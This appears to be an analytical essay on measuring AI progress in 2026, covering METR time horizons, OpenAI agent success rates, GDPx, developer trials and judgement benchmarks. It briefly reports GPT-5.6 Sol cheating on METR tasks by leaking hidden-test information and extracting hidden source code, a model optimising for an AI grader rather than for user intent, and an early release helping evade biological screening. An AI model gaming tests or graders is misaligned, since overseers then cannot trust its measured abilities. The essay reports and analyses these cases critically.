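The last interval is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. In January it had raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but people had completed timed attempts on only five of the 31. The extra tasks still lowered the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the best estimate to 2.3 times. They also shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, partly because GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

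By May 2026 METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. In June METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, and METR could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. The results were consistent with progress roughly on trend.

Later that month, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated in the same harness. In one task, the model put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the runs in which it cheated. METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.2 in words, as "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". METR based this assessment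 mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic.

In November Kinniment and colleagues reported that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR had added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and that some abilities were still growing exponentially. The growth therefore does not depend on the old tasks, nearly all of which the best models could already complete.

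January's estimate is one doubling every 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. At that rate, horizons grow about sevenfold a year, and a company that follows the trend and releases a model every two months lengthens its horizon by about 38% with each release. Over the same two months, the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index would raise a score of 95% by about one point. Models released since Sinha and colleagues wrote have thus repeated the broad pattern of small gains on short tests and large gains in task length. METR's tasks also require knowledge and planning, so the results cannot show how much of the growth comes from models making fewer slips.

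### How far to trust the hours

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects mainly to the human timings. The main part of the original task set had about three successful timings per task, mostly from people whom METR's staff knew professionally. These people were new to the material, and METR paid them by the hour, with a speed bonus only for the fastest. When METR timed people on problems from its own software, the engineers who maintained that software were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors, so a task listed at five hours might take a specialist one hour.

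METR concedes much of this. On its method page, it advises readers to think of the times as those of a new hire or a freelancer, and says they are probably too long even for an expert. If they were all too long by the same factor, every horizon would shrink by that factor and the doubling time would stay the same. Witkin replies that the errors need not be uniform, because specialists might save more time on long tasks than on short ones, which would make true growth slower than METR's curve.

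*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), supports METR's estimate of how fast the horizons are growing, but also Witkin's doubts about their length in hours. The reanalysis carried the uncertainty in the human timings through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, and the intervals around the horizons widened by 14%, far less than Witkin had expected. However, a systematic error in the timings as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. The data could not show whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time as well.

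Equal multiples may also represent unequal progress, the same problem that Lewis raised about points on the index. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This makes the climb from GPT-4 to the models of early 2025 less impressive than it looks, but it doesn't affect the later rise from one hour to twelve, which lies wholly above that range.

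The tasks are also tidier than most work. A program scores each one, the environment rarely changes unless the model changes it, and a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty and limited resources. No model they tested succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half, which Witkin thinks should have been the main finding. But Kwa and colleagues found that models improved at a similar rate on both halves and did not plateau on the messier one. They accept that progress could still be slower on the full range of a software engineer's work. METR has since found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting levels. OpenAI reports that its models do less well on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. Models remain even weaker on METR's separate tests of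 judgement.

Whether a 50% success rate is useful depends on whether someone checks the result. One contributor to *Misplaced panic over AI progress* calls such a rate transformative where a person reviews the output and a disaster where it goes straight to a customer. Suppose a task takes a person four hours, and after a failed attempt the person has to do the whole task by hand. At 50% success, the model saves working time on average only if checking its output takes less than two hours; at 80%, the limit rises to 3.2 hours.

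METR also publishes 80% horizons, which have grown at a similar rate. It does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. They can be roughly estimated by extending the fitted curve. If a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, its 99% horizon is about 1/200 of its 50% horizon. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, that is three or four minutes.

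### Which work benefits

Compounding matters most in work with many dependent steps, such as moving a large program to a new database, where one uncorrected error spoils the result and nobody checks along the way. METR's definition of a long task excludes large amounts of work made up of separate short tasks. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

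Suppose a model copies 500 invoices into a ledger, and a new release raises its accuracy per invoice from 99% to 99.5%. The number of mistakes falls from about five to two or three, which saves a few corrections. But if the whole ledger has to be right at the first attempt, the chance of success rises about twelvefold, from 0.7% to 8%. The firm would still have to check the ledger. To get a perfect one 95% of the time, it would need an accuracy of about 99.99% per invoice.

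Checking the work in stages removes most of the compounding. If a clerk reviews the ledger after every 20 invoices, the share of batches with a mistake falls from 18% with the old model to about 10% with the new one. The clerk has less to correct, but the old model was already usable.

A short question takes only one step, so errors don't compound. The better model gives one fewer wrong answer in 200, and few people would notice. Compounding also doesn't matter when a job fails because of something the model cannot do or find out. If a contract review depends on what the client agreed by telephone, a model that makes half as many errors on the other 99 points will still get the review wrong.

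## What newer models changed in professional work

OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often their models finish work assigned by the companies' own employees. These requests are messier than benchmark tasks because some are vague, some depend on information the model cannot get, and a few may be impossible.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

The most detailed figures are in the November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). They cover tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents, grouped by how long a person would have needed. The table shows the share that agents finished without human help, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

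| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company produces such numbers. An AI agent judges whether each task succeeded. The hours are also estimates, whereas METR times people on most of its tasks. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If researchers tend to abandon failed attempts without comment, many failures will be left out and the published success rate will be too high. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so those figures are not exactly comparable with the September ones.

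Agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI estimates that, between the start of August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but in only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

A task that an agent did not finish alone may still have succeeded with a researcher's help. In the six months before the September edition, researchers stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If that was still true in October, when agents finished 35% of all four-to-eight-hour tasks alone, then more than 70% succeeded with or without help. Udinmwen (2026) is therefore misleading when he writes, in a TechRadar article on these figures, that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks".

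OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it meant a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The human direction matters a lot, because a month later agents working alone still failed to finish about two in three tasks of four to eight hours.

The rise since March may also be partly due to which tasks researchers chose to delegate. If they gave agents only the two kinds of work above, and 30% of the tasks were monitoring, the overall success rate would be 41%. If they then noticed that monitoring went well and raised its share to 60%, the rate would climb to 57% with the same model. Monitoring was in fact one of the uses that grew notably between January and August.

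Growing trust can also lower the rate, because people give the model harder tasks as they come to trust it. OpenAI saw researchers delegate longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on, and such a shift can hide a real improvement in the model. Grouping tasks by how long they would take a person removes part of this effect, but two three-hour tasks can still differ greatly in difficulty.

OpenAI warns that its figures do not isolate changes in capability, but a change in the mix of tasks probably does not account for the whole doubling. If it did, the March tasks would have had to be harder than a set made up entirely of inference code, because the March rate was 23% and the autumn agents reached 25% on such code. The comparison is rough, since the 25% covers tasks of all lengths.

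The gain also spans several releases. Between March and October, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. If researchers moved to each one as it came out, their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose by an average of 7 or 8 percentage points per release, and improvements to the harness would account for some of that. A researcher who delegates ten such tasks a week would see less than one extra success a week after each upgrade, which is easy to miss.

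The median researcher's daily use of the agents, valued at list prices, rose from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. OpenAI attributes the rise to several things, including a shift to more expensive models, so the increase is poor evidence of how much more work got done. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents. That question compares having agents with having none, so the answers don't show how much people would give up to have this year's agent instead of last year's.

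Two observations in the September edition are closer to results. Fewer researchers were asking for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had taken over the questions. Attendance also fell at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

In interviews, however, staff criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They said humans had come up with the ideas sampled from the development of GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later. METR found the same weakness in judgement when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports.

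### Naam's case against the benchmarks

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, doubts that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed, as he wrote in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026). He used data from OpenAI and Google to support a more specific argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026).

He begins with the tasks behind METR's time horizons. These must be tasks that can be scored mechanically as successes or failures, which favours clear-cut problems over the messier ones in real work. Forecasters extend METR's curve as if it described real work, and some conclude that by next year AI will complete tasks that would take people years.

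Naam compares that curve with the company data at an 80% success rate. Extending METR's measure to the best model of 1 September 2026 gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the horizon he derives for OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one for Google (about 9 minutes). He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply, so the gap is widening.

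Google's data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. In an October safety report on the same model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI was automating some components with people still involved. That fits Naam's account, since a model that can be trusted alone for only a few minutes at a time would leave the rest to people.

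OpenAI's published success rates provide a check on the 12-minute figure. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length lowers the logarithm of the odds of success (the log odds) by a fixed amount. In October the odds were 46 to 54 for the shorter tasks and 35 to 65 for the longer ones. If the typical lengths were 2.8 and 5.7 hours, one doubling lowered the log odds by 0.46, from −0.16 to −0.62. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, or log odds of 1.39. To reach that rate, the 2.8-hour length would have to be halved about 3.4 times, to roughly 16 minutes. The same calculation for March and for a 50% success rate gives the other values in this table.

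| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Naam's 12 minutes is therefore close to what these rates imply. But his finding of slow growth depends on using the 80% horizon. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is within the interval METR gave for its own trend. The 80% horizon barely moved, but it is much less certain because both of OpenAI's rates are far below 80%. If agents had finished 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the same method would put the 80% horizon at 28 minutes.

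Naam responds to the objections that the ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead, and that some of the tasks may be impossible.

The 26.7-hour figure comes from converting ECI scores into time horizons, well beyond the range in which anyone could check the conversion. METR never measured a horizon that long. When Naam matches the conversion to the models in the company data, the ratios drop to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

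The gap is smaller still at a success rate of 50%, where METR does have measurements. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, compared with roughly 2.2 hours for OpenAI's agents in October. Much of the remaining gap may come from whose working time is used to measure task length. METR times people who are new to the material, and specialists can be at least five times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume researchers who know the company's code, 2.2 hours at OpenAI could correspond to 11 hours or more on METR's scale.

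An Anthropic lead could not explain a gap anywhere near a hundredfold, because the two companies' best models were within a few ECI points of each other in September. Anthropic does report rapid change in its own work. By its measure, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. But Anthropic counts Claude as leading when it completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself supplies some of the ratings. This measure cannot be converted into a time horizon. Naam wants Anthropic to publish data like OpenAI's, and he calls it irresponsible that the company made METR redact the most compelling evidence from its November assessment.

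Impossible tasks matter more, such as speeding up a program that is already as fast as it can be or reproducing a result that was wrong to begin with. If a fifth of all tasks were like this, even a perfect model could not succeed more than 80% of the time. Leaving them out of the calculation above would raise the 80% horizon to 19 minutes in March and 44 minutes in October. The October figure would still be far below 26.7 hours, but the growth would look quite different, at 2.3-fold in seven months compared with about threefold on METR's trend. The one-fifth share is only an assumption, but the calculation shows that a modest number of impossible tasks could produce the stagnation that Naam sees.

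Naam is right that a benchmark horizon is a bad guide to how long a job one can leave to an agent unsupervised, though his largest ratio does not hold up. METR's own work points the same way. Its *Progress Report* (2026) lists a note about code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench but that the real projects would not accept. Naam's claim about slow growth is much weaker, because it covers four months and holds at one success rate.

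Neither claim supports the view that new models add little. Naam is comparing progress with forecasts of superintelligence, and progress can be fast even if it falls far short of those forecasts. According to OpenAI's figures, agents finished twice as many of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October as in March.

### GDPx and the choice of hard work

Company records cannot show how much of the improvement is due to the models, because the tasks change every month. Benchmarks of professional work keep the tasks fixed. One of the newest is GDPx, whose 206 tasks SemiAnalysis made with 14 specialised data partners. The tasks cover 11 fields: chip design, hardware design, materials science, biology, cybersecurity, software engineering, finance, quantitative trading, law, AI alignment, and recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI).

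GDPx chooses its fields differently from most broad benchmarks. Kan and colleagues left out government and real estate because they expect frontier models to matter less there. They criticise OpenAI's GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for picking fields by their share of the economy or by O*NET, a standard classification of occupations. Their selection makes GDPx good at detecting progress in difficult work, but a rising score is no reason to expect better results in government or real estate, and its scores are a poor measure of average progress across the whole economy.

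When GDPx came out on 1 November 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. By 26 November GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 16.4%. Google's best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, came fifth with 10.9%.

Opus 5.5 scored 12% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3%, but they come from different companies and price tiers, so the difference doesn't measure how much one release improved on its predecessor. GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor is GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-6 Astra was on the first leaderboard, it scored at most 12%, because Opus 5.5 ranked first. In that case, the upgrade added at least 7 points.

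The difference between 12% and 19.3% is about 15 of the 206 tasks. If every task counts equally, the standard error of this difference is at most 3.6 points with the unpaired method, which gives a 95% interval from just above zero to about 14 points. The improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Chance could easily produce the 2.9-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2.

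SemiAnalysis publishes a second leaderboard because scores on its main one reflect refusals and safety restrictions as well as capability. The main leaderboard covers all 11 fields, and safety classifiers lower the scores of models such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. The second leaderboard leaves out those three fields. It also gives partial credit, because the law and finance tasks are normally graded all-or-nothing and are so hard that few models pass any of them.

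All-or-nothing grading can hide improvement. Suppose a contract review has to catch ten problems. An older model catches six and a newer one catches nine, but both score zero. Partial credit would show a rise from 60% to 90%. Which method is better depends on who will use the result. A lawyer who reads the contract anyway benefits when the model catches three more problems, but a firm that wants to send the review straight to a client still can't, because the review misses one.

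Refusals also affect which leaderboard is the better guide. The main one is better for a biologist whose requests the classifier blocks, and the alternative is better for an accountant. The source of refusals can also change from one release to the next with little effect on the user. Kan and colleagues found weaker classifiers on GPT-6.2 Astra than on GPT-6 Astra, but the new model itself declined tasks that the old classifiers had blocked.

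Kan and colleagues also suggest why users and benchmarks disagree. Gemini 4 Neon was the most fashionable model in November, and some people called it the best in the world, yet it came sixth on GDPx with 10.1%. Kan and colleagues think most people who praised it don't have problems hard enough to push the top models to their limits, so their opinions reflect how pleasant a model is to work with. Kan and colleagues rank OpenAI's latest models first but find them extremely unpleasant to work with. If they are right, a professional with ordinary work could prefer the lower-scoring model and find the more capable one a step backwards.

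Even the best-scoring model leaves about four-fifths of the benchmark unsolved. A gain of 7 points in a month can therefore be large compared with earlier models but barely change whom a firm needs to employ. Argo-Bench, which simulates a delivery business, showed larger gains from single upgrades, but its tasks are easier for current models.

### Trials with real workers

Benchmarks leave out the person who writes the request, waits for the result, and corrects it. A controlled trial can include that person, and METR has run two with software developers.

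In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI use for each task. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. This gap is a reason to distrust casual reports that a new model is better or worse, because people who mistake a slowdown for a speed-up are unlikely to notice a gain of a few per cent between releases.

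METR repeated the experiment with newer tools later that year. Developers who had taken part in the first trial took about 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took about 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so the second trial alone does not establish that AI helped. But for the returning developers, the best estimate went from a clear slowdown to a likely speedup within a year. METR concluded that the more recent models speed developers up materially, and that the speedup is probably larger than its raw data indicate.

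METR's trial understates how much time AI saves because some developers declined to join, not wanting to work without AI, and others held back the tasks on which they expected AI to save the most time. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 60% of the time on three of them and 5% on the other seven. The average saving is 21.5%, but if the developer keeps the first three tasks out of the trial, METR measures 5%.

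This distortion grows as models improve, because developers lose more by working a day without AI. A series of such trials could therefore show diminishing returns even while the actual benefit was rising.

Work habits have also changed, and many developers now run several agents at once. An agent might need 90 minutes for a change the developer could have made in an hour, but with three agents working side by side, the developer finishes three changes in that time. A trial that records time per task would count each one as a slowdown. For these reasons, METR now considers this type of trial unreliable. It is changing the design and looking into other methods, such as automated analysis of the records coding agents leave.

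Both trials compared AI with no AI, not a new model with its predecessor, so the change in results between them reflects better harnesses, different tasks and another year of practice as well as better models. To isolate the effect of a release, METR would have to randomly assign each task to the old or the new model, in the same harness and preferably without telling the developer which. That would also reduce the selection problem, because no developer would have to work without AI.

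Such a trial would need to be large. The confidence interval in METR's 2025 trial extended roughly 15 to 20 percentage points either side of the estimate. Narrowing that to about 5 points would take some ten times as many tasks, or around 2,500, and the time saved by two models released a couple of months apart may well differ by less than 5 points. Both models would probably have been replaced by the time METR had collected the data.

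## Tasks on which newer models gain little or get worse

A user may see no gain from a new model because the older one already did the work well enough, or because the new one is better in a way that people don't notice. The new model may also be no better, because a skill is hard to train when nobody can quickly check the result. Any of these could explain the nearly flat scores on HealthBench, the health conversations in the UK AI Security Institute's study. Most of the advice may already have been adequate, the noisy grader may have missed an improvement, or there may have been little improvement.

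The explanation affects what a user should expect from later models. If current models already do a task well enough, later models have nothing to improve. Gains too small to notice in one release can add up over several, and a skill that is hard to train may improve once companies find a better way to score it.

### Work the older model could already do

All six models in the Institute's study could solve the same 71 of the 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, so for anyone whose work resembled those 71, ten months of releases added little to the range of tasks a model could solve.

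Even a large relative improvement is hard to notice when mistakes are rare. Suppose an older model gets 2% of everyday requests wrong and its successor gets 1% wrong. Someone who makes ten requests a day would see one fewer mistake every ten days. To be reasonably sure of the difference, they would have to check about 1,130 answers from each model. That would take nearly four months per model, and the developer would probably have replaced both by then.

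Newer models can also gain little in specialised work. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the model remained highly capable in biology but showed "mixed changes relative to earlier models rather than a distinct step change". Safety filters probably don't explain this, because SecureBio also had access to an unreleased version without biological safeguards. The tests may have been too easy to show further gains, or OpenAI may not have improved the model much in biology.

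### What people notice

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) measured how close people thought ten models came to expert answers. Its 47 volunteers worked in fields such as software, education, health care and law. Each put the same 62 questions to every model through the model's ordinary web page, with the default settings. The questions covered reasoning, mathematics, coding, conversation, safety and professional knowledge.

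The volunteers then compared each answer with one that experts had written and agreed on. They rated the model's answer from 1 (completely unfaithful to the expert answer) to 5 (completely faithful), without seeing which model had produced it. The researchers converted each of the 29,140 ratings, *R*, into a deviation from the expert answer, (5 − *R*)/4, which ranges from 0% for a completely faithful answer to 100% for a completely unfaithful one.

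Eight of the ten models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, had average deviations between 77.6% and 80.5%, a range of 2.9 points. Failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none, so the researchers also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the true difference between two models is smaller than a chosen limit. All 28 pairs of these models passed with a limit of 5 points, and 24 passed with a limit of 3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did far better, with average deviations of 47.0% and 49.4%.

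This could mean that most companies have hit the same ceiling. Aledhari and colleagues list diminishing returns, similar training methods and a limitation of their own measure as possible explanations. The last seems most likely. The eight models received average ratings of 1.8 to 1.9, between "completely unfaithful" and "mostly unfaithful", which is hard to reconcile with how well some of them did on expert exams. GPT-5.2 scored about 6 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but the volunteers ranked it far lower.

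Part of the problem is that each question had only one reference answer, so a correct answer with a different emphasis could receive a low rating. Aledhari and colleagues argue that style alone cannot explain the results, because the references all had the same neutral style, but the gap between the two groups of models ranged from 0 to 73 points across questions. The raters also agreed well with one another. But this doesn't rule out differences in content as an explanation, since two good answers to an open question may discuss different points.

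Claude and ChatGPT differed by only 1.2 points when software scored how similar their answers were to the references, compared with 33.5 points in the human ratings. The researchers conclude that people notice a quality that such software misses. But the volunteers may have been responding to something other than similarity to the references. They had collected the answers themselves before the models' names were removed, and most used chatbots at least 40 times a week, so some may have recognised a model by its style.

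The study compares different companies' models from about the same time, so it cannot show how much any release improved on its predecessor. It suggests that people can give almost the same ratings to models whose measured abilities are quite different. The difference they noticed had little to do with which model was newer, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out about three months before GPT-5.2.

### What a preference rating measures

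A more common way to measure what people notice is to have them choose between two answers, as on LM Arena. Its operators turn the votes into ratings on a scale like the Elo scale used in chess. If one model's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the expected share of comparisons it wins is:

share won = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

| Lead in points | Comparisons won |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 53% |
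| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

People prefer the lower-rated of two models in 47 of every 100 comparisons when the models are 20 points apart, a gap that can span several places on a crowded leaderboard. It takes nearly 1,200 votes to distinguish such a lead from chance at the usual 95% level. If someone tries both models on 20 prompts, there is about a 49% chance that the higher-rated model wins on 10 or fewer.

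Small leads add up over several releases. If each of five releases beats the one before it by 20 points, the fifth is 100 points ahead of the model before the first, and people should prefer it in 64% of comparisons. A customer who skipped the releases in between might notice that difference, though the older model would still win more than a third of the time.

A newer model with a small average lead can also have a large lead on difficult work. Suppose two models are equally good on the easiest four-fifths of prompts, splitting the votes evenly, and the newer one wins 65% of the time on the rest. Its overall share is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 65% = 53%, a lead of about 20 rating points. On the hard prompts alone, its lead would be about 108 points. A user with only easy prompts would be right to see no difference, even though the newer model is clearly better on hard ones.

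Votes are also an imperfect guide to accuracy. Aledhari and colleagues note that fluency and formatting influence which answer people prefer. A voter who doesn't know the correct answer may choose the one that sounds more confident, so a release that makes fewer factual errors could be rated no higher.

### Releases that people liked less

Creative writing got worse in one release even as the model's general scores rose. Benjamin Todd's *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (December 2026) finds that the best models' ratings for creative writing have risen steadily on Text Arena, where people compare two models' work side by side, except for a brief decline with Claude Opus 4.8. Users complained a great deal about that model. It still scored higher than Opus 4.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so it could have been an upgrade for a programmer but not for a novelist.

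Readers may soon struggle to notice further improvement in short passages. In a *New York Times* quiz in 2026, they preferred AI-generated text to passages by writers such as Cormac McCarthy and Ursula Le Guin more than half the time. Todd also reports that about a fifth of books in 2026 were more than 25% AI-generated, and that they brought in about 10% of revenue. Those figures are good evidence that people will buy such books, but they can't show whether this year's models write better ones than last year's, because sales also depend on how many people use AI for writing.

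In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted, a fault he had thought newer models no longer had. He found that most of the feedback was negative, and his impression was that people now feel they have about enough artificial intelligence and would like some "artificial wisdom". At the launch, Sam Altman called the models very smart but said OpenAI had "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with".

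Online reactions are not a controlled comparison with GPT-6 Astra, and people with complaints may post more than others. But SemiAnalysis staff, who ranked the model first on GDPx, also found it unpleasant to work with, so the complaints did not come only from people with easy work. If a user has to explain a request three times, that may use up the time a more capable model would have saved.

Mowshowitz adds that Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. Training could plausibly cause this. When a company cannot check work with a program, it can have another model grade it, and reinforcement learning then rewards whatever the grader scores highly. If the grader gives thorough answers higher scores, for example, the model may learn to do more than the user asked for, and some users would find it worse even though its scores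 had risen.

Safeguards can also get worse from one release to the next. SecureBio tested whether models would help someone evade biological screening, with OpenAI's separate safety classifiers switched off. Earlier pre-release models such as GPT-6 Astra had often refused, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely did. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. SecureBio caught this regression before the launch with a test that had a clear expected result. Such tests are much harder to design for a model's prose style or its grasp of what people want.

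### Skills that are hard to check

Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a research direction. A program can test thousands of attempts at a coding problem within hours. A research direction may take months to prove useful, and even then people may disagree about whether another would have been better.

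In METR's June tests, Claude Mythos 5 generally outperformed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on hard software tasks. But on a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. METR also saw it occasionally misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks.

METR's November tests also covered judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, METR rated some newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". A design can apparently pass METR's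 bar even if its staff would not want to use it.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) tests a similar skill on a much larger scale. It had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals in four fields, using only literature available in 2025, and compared the proposals with what researchers in those fields published in 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches.

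A mismatch isn't necessarily a fault, because a model could have found good ideas that people had overlooked. Experts therefore compared proposals and papers without knowing which came from AI. They judged that the AI proposals trailed the human papers most in expected success and least in presentation. They gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper, which is evidence against the model having found good ideas that people missed. The comparison is demanding because researchers don't publish most of the ideas that fail. It also measures the proposals' quality at one time, not how fast they were improving.

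Anthropic's *TASTE* benchmark (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 generated the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs on which the researchers were strongly confident and agreed well. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal that the researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 did so 60% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would do so 77% of the time.

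The standard error of Fable 5's score is about 5 points, so its 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. Fable 5 was therefore probably worse than experienced researchers at this task, and may have done little better than chance. But 92 pairs are too few to show a modest change from one release to the next. Even a drop to 50% in a successor's score would be inconclusive, because the unpaired 95% interval on the difference would run from a loss of 24 points to a gain of 4.

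The order of the options can also distort tests of this kind. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) presents Taste-Bench, a set of 502 two-choice questions about research and engineering, and notes that many models change their answers when the two options are swapped. Its main score therefore counts a question as correct only if the model answers correctly in both orders. A model that always picks the first option scores zero, and one that guesses at random each time scores about 25%. An evaluator who showed each pair only once could mistake a change in order bias for a change in judgement.

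### Low scores and slow improvement

Most of these results show that models are still weak at judgement. Todd argues that this is separate from whether their judgement is improving, though people often confuse the two. A model that goes from 10% to 30% in a year is improving faster than one that goes from 85% to 90%, although it is still much worse. Many tests of realistic work measure only how well models perform now. Hong, for example, tested six models on Epoch AI's work and found that none met the standard expected of its employees, but models can improve a great deal before any of them meets that standard.

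Todd bases his estimate of the rate of improvement partly on LMCA, a benchmark from the nonprofit Redwood Research with more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Experts and models both score each argument, and the evaluators compare the two sets of scores. Todd finds steady, rapid improvement over three years. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match human experts in the first half of 2028.

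METR found that models are worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but they may still be catching up quickly. The projected date for closing the gap is less certain than the past trend, because it assumes that the last part of the gap will close as fast as the earlier parts. Agreement with experts is also an imperfect target, since experts in philosophy may be wrong. Even so, three years of repeated measurements are better evidence of how fast models are improving than a single low score.

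Todd gives two reasons why hard-to-check skills should keep improving. Tasks differ in how hard they are to check, so the usual training methods can still work on those that are harder to check, only more slowly. Some of what a model learns from mathematics or code also carries over to other work. He adds examples from paid work, including a legal benchmark on which the best score rose from zero to about 16% between March and November 2026. He also quotes Ken Griffin, the head of a large hedge fund, who in January described AI's output as mostly "garbage". Four months later, Griffin said that agents were doing in hours or days work that had taken people with advanced degrees weeks or months.

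Griffin's remark is an anecdote, and better harnesses may account for some of the change. The main dispute is over how much training on checkable problems also improves judgement. If the effect is large, companies can keep training models on these problems and expect their judgement to improve too. Mythos 5's uneven results in June suggest that judgement does not keep pace. Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, but he thinks they are still improving fast and are only a couple of years behind.

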